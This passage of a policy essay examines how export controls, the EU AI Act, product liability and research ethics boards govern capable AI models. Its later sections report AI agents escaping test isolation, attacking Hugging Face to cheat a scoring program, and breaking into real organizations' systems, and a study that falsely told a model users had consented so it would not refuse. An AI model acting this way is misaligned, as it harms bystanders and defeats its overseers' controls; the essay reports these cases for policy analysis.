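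Other evidence suggests the opposite. The warning came from Amazon, which would lose money if Anthropic did badly. An official told Axios that before sending the letter, the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. If the government did approve Fable 5 beforehand, as the person close to the company said, it could have blocked the model more easily then. The government also lifted the controls within three weeks. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

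A real security concern probably started the process. Officials' bad relationship with Anthropic may have made them less willing to accept its explanation, and Hegseth's remarks did not help. Commerce could fairly easily have answered suspicions of unfair treatment by showing that it had applied the same test to other companies' models.

### Congress asks for the test

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked:

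- whether the agencies had gone through the identification process for emerging technology;
- what technical evaluations supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk;
- whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard;
- whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and how long it had to do so;
- what would lead Commerce to lift the restriction.

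They asked for a reply by 26 June. Commerce does not appear to have published one, though Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, answered some similar questions at a House hearing in July.

Kessler said there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments take part when the Bureau considers a licence application, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler may be right about the military-intelligence regulation, but his answer does not resolve whether the emerging-technology law required a review, because under that law agencies have to identify a technology before Commerce can control it.

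When asked about Amazon, Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the Bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the Center found even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is puzzling that a weakness in them led to a worldwide ban. The Center may have reached that view only after 12 June, or officials may have judged that even strong safeguards were not enough for this model, but outsiders can't tell without a published evaluation.

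On 4 August five Democratic senators were still asking for the government's standards, its legal authority and a way for companies to appeal. In their letter, which Sen. Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they accepted that officials may have been responding to real security concerns. The senators warned that customers may choose Chinese models if they can't predict whether an American one will stay available.

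### A lawsuit without a ruling

A court might have answered the legal questions. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also relied on the exemption for informational materials.

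Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". With the suit over, Commerce can make the same legal argument again, and other companies can dispute it.

### What the letter could not supply

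Export control let the government make a company withdraw a model the same evening, under threat of criminal penalties. A software security team or a list of flaws could not have done that. Export control worked even though the model was already on sale and nobody had proved a defect in the ordinary sense. Anthropic has itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a transparent process set out in law.

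But the order did not say how capable a model has to be before it needs a licence. If the standard was the ability to write the exploit in Amazon's report, at least eight other models should have come under the same control. If the standard was the ability to outperform every other model at exploitation, Mythos 5 met it without any jailbreak, and the question about Fable 5 was how reliably its safeguards blocked access to that ability. A developer trying to avoid a similar order would need to know which standard officials had in mind, because each calls for different tests and repairs.

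Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay out of the voluntary review created by a June 2026 executive order. That threat may well persuade companies to show officials their models before release. But Anthropic had already let the government test Fable 5, and it still received the letter three days after launch.

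## Can a product safety review judge a product that has no single purpose?

Anthropic could not have known in advance which ability would lead officials to restrict its models. European product safety law is more predictable, because the maker first states what the product is for and regulators judge it against that statement. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies this method to AI systems. The method suits a tool that sorts job applications but fits badly with a general-purpose model, which has countless uses and whose maker can disclaim the troublesome ones.

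### How a product gets its mark

The manufacturer of a cordless angle grinder, a power tool with a spinning disc, first writes down the tool's intended purpose, which is cutting metal and stone. It then looks for hazards in that use, such as a disc that shatters, and in foreseeable misuse, such as removing the guard to reach a tight corner. The law sets general safety requirements, and European standards bodies work out the technical details in "harmonised standards". A product that follows these standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

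Next, a conformity assessment has to show that the product meets the requirements. Manufacturers can often do this themselves, but some riskier products need a notified body, an outside organization that a government has approved for the job. Finally, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the grinder and sells it.

Thieves use angle grinders to cut bicycle locks. This use is foreseeable, but it plays little part in a product safety assessment, because the grinder neither hurts its user nor breaks down when it cuts a lock. A grinder that does well in the assessment may even be more useful to thieves.

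The AI Act uses the same vocabulary. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definition of intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and a deployer is an organization that uses the system.

Only "high-risk" systems go through the full process. A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under other EU safety law. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery and software for sorting CVs as examples. None of the eight areas covers writing exploits, so even a tool sold openly for that purpose would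 not normally be high-risk.

Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse. But a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so this requirement leaves out many systems that people could easily misuse.

### Ruling out uses on paper

A company that sells a general assistant can't list everything customers might do with it. It could say nothing about hiring or exam marking and argue that it never intended those uses. A lawyer quoted in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* thought providers could defend this position, since failing to prevent a use is different from designing for it. Regulators could answer that by knowingly allowing a use, a company has accepted it as a purpose.

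The European Commission has since taken the stricter view. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, particularly when the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. Ruling out recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter using the product. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and expects providers to find it hard to rebut.

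The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines would stop companies from excluding a use in small print while promoting it elsewhere. But a company can still avoid the high-risk duties by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials, without changing what the assistant can do.

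A company that rules out a use also reduces its duties to others. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the customer becomes the provider, and the original company normally has to help with the new assessment. Under the amended Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original company need not help if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which leaves the customer with a provider's duties but without the information it needs to carry them out.

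Some customers may not know they have become providers. A lawyer at William Fry called the rules that can make them providers a "massive time bomb". Suppose Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications and one employee at a client does it anyway. According to CEE Legal Matters, it is unclear whether that would make the client the provider of a high-risk system, which could bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

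*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes even harder cases, such as recruiters who rank candidates themselves but ask an assistant to summarize the CVs. The think tank that published the paper had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading of the rules. Still, a summary that leaves out a candidate's best qualification can hurt them as much as a low score.

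### One model, three products

Suppose the company with the exploit-writing model sells it as a general assistant. A software firm builds a hiring tool that sends the model CVs and gets back a ranked list. A medical manufacturer builds the model into a device that reads patients' vital signs and nurses' notes after surgery and warns of trouble.

| | General assistant | Hiring tool | Medical device |
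|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the provider? | The model company | The software firm | The device manufacturer |
| Main duties for the product | Telling people they are dealing with AI and marking AI-made content | Managing risks, checking data, keeping records, allowing human oversight, and showing accuracy and security | The same as for the hiring tool, plus medical device law |
| Who assesses conformity? | Nobody, unless the assistant counts as high-risk | The software firm itself | A notified body |
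| When do the AI Act's duties apply? | Already in force | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The software firm has become the provider of a high-risk system by giving the model a new purpose, even though it hasn't changed the model. Employers that use the tool must tell candidates they are using it and assign someone competent to oversee it. The hospital has similar duties as a deployer of the medical device. The model company must agree in writing with both providers on what information and technical access it will give them. Schnurr points out that this duty has no exception for companies that have ruled out high-risk uses, so it is unclear how much those companies can withhold.

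Both assessments would examine real dangers. A good assessment of the hiring tool might show that it marks down older applicants, and a notified body should find out how often the medical device misses a patient in danger. Neither would normally test for exploits. If the hiring tool has a chat window that someone could misuse, the software firm might have to consider them, but it could sensibly close off the window and stop there. Doing so would not make the model any less capable in the assistant.

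### Duties that stay with the model

The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, after the models had spread into many kinds of product. A supplier that trains a model knows far more about it than the firms that build on it, and one weakness or dangerous ability can reach thousands of products at once. Asking each software firm to examine the whole model again made little sense.

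The Act therefore distinguishes AI systems, which people use, from the general-purpose models inside them. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to firms that build on it, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy on copyright. With small exceptions, these duties apply whatever the model is for.

The EU AI Act places more duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The Act ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, mention help with chemical and biological weapons and with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must test these models, including with hostile prompts; assess and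 reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can do this.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company's model took 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is well under the old American export threshold but almost twice the European one. The company can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

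These rules also reach further than export control in where they apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts making a model available through an API as placing it on the market, so the company can't avoid its duties by keeping the weights on an American server. Publishing the weights doesn't remove the systemic-risk duties either.

Only the Act's systemic-risk duties would reliably make the company ask how well its model writes exploits. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. But they don't extend the conformity assessment to models, so the model needs no review by a notified body, no CE mark and no approval before release.

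### What the 2026 amendments changed

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the harmonised standards and many of the national authorities that would supervise providers were late. Without a standard, a firm that has to show its hiring tool is "appropriately" accurate has much less to rely on than a grinder manufacturer, which can draw on decades of experience.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of purposes and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission must also ask the standards bodies for standards that let companies comply with the AI Act and other product law together.

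A private firm that puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027 can keep selling it under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This concession is reasonable for a product whose design changes slowly, such as an angle grinder, but it gives firms selling AI products a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

The regulation also narrowed the term "safety component". A component has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Legislators kept a second test, which covers components whose failure would endanger someone. Neither test is much use for exploit writing, because the danger arises when the model works.

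In one area, though, legislators no longer relied on purpose alone. From 2 December 2026, the regulation bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Many of the tools people use for this are general image generators, whose makers could truthfully say they did not intend this use. So the ban also covers a system whose design, training or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if it lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, companies may still develop the technical capability but may not release it without reasonable protection against misuse.

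Legislators could write a similar rule for exploits, and product law would then cover at least one dangerous capability directly. That rule would be harder to apply because security teams have lawful reasons to ask for exploits, whereas a filter can usually block every request for a sexual image of a real person with little effect on other users.

### When someone changes the product

A conformity assessment covers a product as it was when assessed. If anyone later makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, the system needs a new assessment, and whoever made the change becomes its provider. A change is substantial if it wasn't planned for in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

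Schnurr applies this definition to a retailer that bought a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that judges candidates from videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether it would be one if the retailer only changed the scoring weights in a settings menu, or if the vendor replaced the underlying model with a newer one, though either change could alter who gets an interview.

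The provider can avoid some of this uncertainty by describing future changes in the original assessment, much as medical device makers do with change plans in the United States. But this gives providers an incentive to describe those changes broadly. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though this would mean more work for companies.

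General assistants pose a bigger difficulty because most have never had a conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare a new version with. If the model company connects its assistant to new tools that make it much better at breaking into networks, the rules on substantial modification don't apply, because they cover only high-risk systems.

The general-purpose model itself has a separate test. A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes its provider if the change to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant enough. As a guide, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a third of the computing that went into training the original. For the company's model that is

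1.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Tuning the same model on 1,000 long examples takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a million times less. A firm could use those examples to make the model better at hacking, or to remove its refusals, and stay far below the threshold. The test is useful because it spares thousands of small firms from duties they couldn't carry out. But it has the same weakness as the old American threshold, because it measures computing rather than what users can get from the model.

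### Who pays after the harm?

Product law also applies after a product has caused harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

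A patient injured because the medical device failed to give a warning could bring a claim under this law. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the device broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. They must also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after sale. A manufacturer that still controls the software through updates can't escape liability just by saying the defect appeared later.

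When the intruder uses the model to break into the hospital, the hospital can't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes isn't covered. Patients whose records leak can't claim for the loss of privacy alone. A patient injured because the attack delayed an operation could claim, but would have to show that the model was defective.

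That patient's best argument would be that the company's safeguards were too weak. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and the recitals extend this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a child playing with a machine. A computer intrusion is hard to fit into that description. If the patient proved a defect, the intruder's part in the harm would not reduce the company's liability. But the patient would also need to find out which model wrote the exploit, which the intruder is unlikely to reveal.

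### Chatbots in American courts

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long separated products from the ideas they contain. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of an encyclopedia as a product after two people relied on it and ate poisonous mushrooms. AI companies could argue that a chatbot's answers are more like the encyclopedia's contents than like an angle grinder.

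A federal judge in Florida partly rejected this argument in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge let her product claims continue where they concerned defects in the app's design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. At this early stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's account was true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

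In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide brought design-defect and failure-to-warn claims over ChatGPT. OpenAI answered in November that the boy had misused the product and broken its terms, which forbid users from bypassing its safety measures. The terms serve a similar purpose here to the exclusions in a European provider's documents. A jury may give them less weight if a company could easily foresee that a distressed teenager would ignore them.

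Both cases concern harm to a user. American law doesn't bar bystanders from suing. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed claims from people whose car was hit by a vehicle with a defective drive shaft. The estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her. Adams was not the user, but the claim still depends on a flaw in how the product treated its user, which is closer to a defective drive shaft than to a well-written exploit.

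In the hospital case, the model gave the intruder what the intruder wanted. Many American courts ask whether a safer design was reasonably available. If a rival had better filters, the hospital could point to them, and courts could treat the missing filters much like a missing guard on a saw. The hospital would struggle to show that the company should have entirely removed the ability that the intruder used, because the same ability helps customers repair their software. The company would also argue that a criminal's deliberate choice caused the damage. If the hospital's loss were purely financial, it usually couldn't rely on strict product liability.

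Liability may still influence companies before anyone is hurt, since insurers and investors dislike lawsuits. But it gives companies a stronger reason to protect distressed users, who can be identified and whose families sue, than to protect strangers who may never find out that a model was involved.

### The case for judging uses

Legislators should keep intended purpose in product reviews rather than replace it with model tests, because most harm from AI products depends on where and how people use them. An error rate that is acceptable for film recommendations could kill someone in intensive care, and no test of the model alone would show whether nurses had stopped listening to its alarms. Medical and employment regulators know these settings, and the people they protect, far better than an office that specializes in models.

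Schnurr gives the example of a hospital with several linked AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An approved update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system's alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed it. Someone has to understand the ward to notice this. Assessing the systems separately could miss the problem, since each could pass on its own.

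The 2026 amendments kept much of this division of labour. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include the company's assistant. Sector authorities still supervise regulated products such as medical devices, and legislators shifted more of the regulation of machinery to that sector's own law.

Purpose-based law also spares the makers of harmless products from irrelevant tests. The firm with the hiring tool shouldn't have to prove that its model can't help make a nerve agent. If every product maker had to assess every capability, large companies would copy the same tests hundreds of times, and small companies would give up.

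That defence is convincing for harms from a use that somebody chose and a regulator understands. It doesn't cover the customer who asks the assistant for an exploit, because no sector regulator is responsible for that use and the victim has no connection with the product. Agents make this problem more common. Schnurr notes that an agent with access to a company's systems might take on a high-risk task without anyone deciding to use it for that purpose, and the Act's rules on changing a system's purpose fit this case poorly.

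## Why do research ethics boards rarely judge what a model can do?

Research ethics boards get involved earlier than reviewers of software, exports and products, who usually see a model once a company has something to ship. Before anyone trains a model, a board could in principle ask whether it might write exploits. In the United States, though, a study normally needs a board's approval only if it involves human subjects, and under federal rules the board is not supposed to weigh what people might later do with the results.

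### What sends a study to a board

American universities and hospitals call their ethics boards institutional review boards (IRBs). The rules for these boards are largely a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men for decades without treating them.

The main rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses.

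The rules apply when a participating federal agency conducts or funds a study, and many universities choose to follow them for other research too. They generally don't cover a company that spends its own money on AI research, although the Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. Some studies with human subjects are also exempt from most requirements. A brief, harmless behavioural experiment on adults who agree in advance can often qualify.

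When a study does need approval, the board weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge researchers expect to gain. When assessing those risks, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, according to a clause reproduced in Penn IRB's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Research* (2023).

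The regulation doesn't explain the clause, but the example suggests a likely reason. Suppose an economist wants to study whether cash payments to poor families lead parents to work less. Board members might try to block the study because they fear legislators would use the result to cut the payments. The clause stops them from deciding which facts the public may learn. It also means they don't have to predict how other people will use a result years later, which they would probably do badly.

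These are good reasons, but the clause stops a board from counting the harm someone might do with new knowledge, even though the board can count the importance of that knowledge in a study's favour. The clause may not apply to model weights, which are arguably a tool rather than knowledge. That would make little difference, because the board would still be weighing risks to subjects, and the future victims of a cyberattack are not subjects.

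### Three AI studies

Suppose a federally funded university team trains a general-purpose model on public web pages. Living people wrote much of the text, but the federal rules cover identifiable information only if it is private, such as a medical record or something people said where they could reasonably expect not to be observed, so a board would usually decide that the project has no human subjects. If the team added patients' records to the training data, the board would ask about the patients' privacy, not about the model's abilities.

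A team that tests whether a model can plan a cyberattack is doing research without human subjects, because it is studying only a model and some computers. If the team recruits volunteers to see how much the model helps a beginner, the volunteers become human subjects. The ethics board would check that they had consented and that the team protected their data. It would not have to decide whether a model that helped them a great deal was safe to release.

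Finally, the team tests whether the model can change people's political opinions. The participants are human subjects, so the board has much more to examine. It asks what the team tells them, whether the messages could upset them, and whether the team will explain any deception afterwards. Even if the model proves extraordinarily persuasive, the board has no duty to consider what a propagandist could do with it.

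| Study | Human subjects | What the board examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on public text | Usually none | Privacy, if the text includes private records | What the finished model can do |
| Planning a cyberattack | None, unless volunteers take part | The volunteers' consent and safety | What an attacker could do with the model |
| Changing people's opinions | The participants | Consent, deception, distress and privacy | What a propagandist could do with the model |

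### The Zurich experiment

A real persuasion study shows that an ethics committee can raise many objections without judging the model. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers used AI to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how the researchers, who have stayed anonymous, randomly assigned posts to three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third condition used a model that the team had trained further on replies that had won deltas.

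For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted that reply, usually after about 15 minutes. The team says one of its members checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. The team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478 of them, leaving out posts that later disappeared from the forum.

| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
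|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on successful replies | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalized replies did as well as about the top 1% of regular users, and the top 2% of those with a long record of winning deltas. The researchers wrote that this was close to a level experts associate with existential risk from AI.

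The figures may overstate how good the models' arguments were. More than half the posts dropped out of the analysis, and a delta shows only that someone found a reply convincing at the time. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) also reports the moderators' finding that accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers may have been persuaded by the invented experiences rather than the arguments. But a propagandist could invent experiences too, so the result is still worrying.

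None of the users had agreed to take part. But the instructions to the profiling model said that the users had given informed consent and that the model did not need to worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The team may have included the false statement about consent to keep the model from refusing.

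### What the Zurich committee did

A University of Zurich researcher had submitted the plan to an ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies, and it was the only one that used AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". Its advice, which was not legally binding, was to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. The team did not tell the users or the moderators about the study, and it broke the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. In its summary, the team nevertheless wrote that the committee had approved the study.

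The university denies that it was responsible, saying in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher started the experiment only after leaving in September. When the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but called the risks minimal. It said suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. The researchers later decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

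The committee's three recommendations concerned the quality of the research and the treatment of the forum and its users. They were sensible, and following them would have left the users better off. But even with everyone's consent, the team could have produced a method for mass persuasion, and the committee's advice did not address who else might use it.

OpenAI had tested its own models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum. The moderators contrasted this with the Zurich experiment because OpenAI had not experimented on people without their consent. A board protecting the forum's users would have had much less to examine in OpenAI's test, even if OpenAI's models had been more persuasive.

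Not knowing how a model will behave also makes it harder to protect subjects. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers can sometimes do without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method would work, the knowledge is valuable enough and they inform people afterwards. Had she been on the committee, she would have checked these conditions and required the moderators' permission.

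Hurst thinks the AI's posing as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from being classed as low-risk, but says she might not have foreseen it. A committee that had asked to see sample replies would have had a better chance of foreseeing it. It would have needed those samples even to judge the risk to the forum's users alone.

### Tests that harmed bystanders

Cybersecurity tests usually have no human participants, but in the summer of 2026 several of them harmed people outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well tens of thousands of AI agents could exploit software weaknesses. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face,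 a platform where developers share AI models.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for a way to cheat.

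The team was fairly independent of OpenAI. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They describe those agents as often unreliable, so the count of 700 attackers should be treated as approximate.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three real organizations during tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

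In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' behaviour. In September, it reported a fourth incident and took a harsher view, finding that the models tended to disregard evidence that their targets were real and would take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In Anthropic's simulation of one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

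Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online after the institute deliberately gave it internet access for a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic mentions no ethics review in its July report or in the new testing practices it announced in August. Wijk and colleagues investigated what the agents did, not how OpenAI had approved the test. Even if one of the companies had consulted an American ethics board, the board would probably have replied that the test had no human subjects, since the people at Hugging Face and the other organizations were bystanders.

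Nobody was studying the people whose private information a model obtained, so a legal argument that they became research subjects would be weak. It would also have come too late, because boards approve a written plan before the work starts. Anthropic's plan described a simulation with no internet connection, and a board that accepted that description would have seen nothing to worry about.

Since then, Anthropic has required testers to verify that the test environment is sealed and that each task has a solution, tell the model which systems it may attack, and watch the test so they can stop it. These precautions have little to do with consent and are closer to how a laboratory contains a dangerous virus.

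### What biology reviewers look for

Biology has its own reviews for dual-use research. The US government's 2012 policy covered 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. The policy generally required review if a project used one of those agents or toxins in one of those kinds of experiment, and training a model involved neither.

In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced that policy and its successors with one based on risk rather than lists of organisms. The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of, for example, making a biological agent more harmful or helping it spread.

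If a project might fit this description, the researcher and a committee at their institution must analyse its risks and benefits before they apply for federal money. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise. An independent government body then makes a recommendation. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

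The institution's committee must examine "potential negative societal consequences", a duty that the human-subjects rules do not give an ethics board. It can also consider information hazards, meaning harms that could follow from making knowledge available. The government evidently thinks a local committee of scientists can make such judgements when the danger is specific enough.

It did not extend this duty to most AI work, however. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including designing new biological agents on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. Suppose one laboratory trains a model that designs viruses, and another applies for a federal grant to make one of those viruses. The second laboratory's plan could need full review, but the first could publish its model without any approval under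 this policy, as could a company whose general-purpose model had the same ability.

There is a good case for concentrating oversight on the laboratory, because a virus design on a computer can't infect anyone, and far more people can run a program than can safely handle a pathogen. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening would also act after a virus has been designed but before anyone has made it.

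But someone planning an attack won't apply for a federal grant. The policy encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research. For AI, it has so far promised only that officials from several agencies will monitor developments. Scientists have also discussed how openly to share computational work, including at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

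As of December 2026, the new system is still incomplete. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the government review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work continues until the guidance and review process are in place. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that the policy is unclear about which institutions need a committee. One part covers institutions whose research has gain-of-function potential, while another covers any that receive federal life sciences money.

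### Attempts to widen ethics review

*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a review that Stanford University built for the social harms its IRB leaves out. Applicants to the university's AI grant programme also had to write a statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields read the statements and discussed changes with some of the applicants. Applicants could receive funding only after completing the process.

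In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. The issues it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the involvement of people the work would affect, dual use, and whether data represented the population. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

Those results are encouraging but limited. The researchers were judging their own projects, and may not have wanted to criticize a panel that controlled their access to future grants. The survey also can't show whether the changes prevented any harm. The panel reviewed proposals, so it could ask what a model might be able to do but couldn't test one that didn't exist yet. Still, unlike an IRB, it could raise dual use and delay funding until it had an answer.

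AI conferences have tried reviewing the ethics of research after it is finished. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, asked authors to discuss the broader impact of their work and let reviewers flag papers for ethical concerns. Out of more than 9,000 submissions, the organizers sent 13 to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds. Researchers could still post a rejected paper or a model online. A company that doesn't submit a paper avoids this review.

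Others would adapt existing boards. *Governing AI-Driven Health Research* (Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined the difficulties IRBs face in universities and companies and recommended ways to prepare them for health research that uses AI. Such research is a natural place to start because it usually involves patients or their records. The recommendations would help less with a cybersecurity test that involves no patients, patient records or federal money.

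### Do boards know enough, and would they take too long?

Many researchers would object that ethics boards don't understand AI. An IRB may have a doctor, a lawyer and a member of the public, but nobody who can tell whether a test environment is secure. The federal rules already let boards invite outside specialists, and the new biology policy requires its review body to include experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biosafety and law enforcement. Good specialists would still be hard to find, since many work for the companies whose models they would review.

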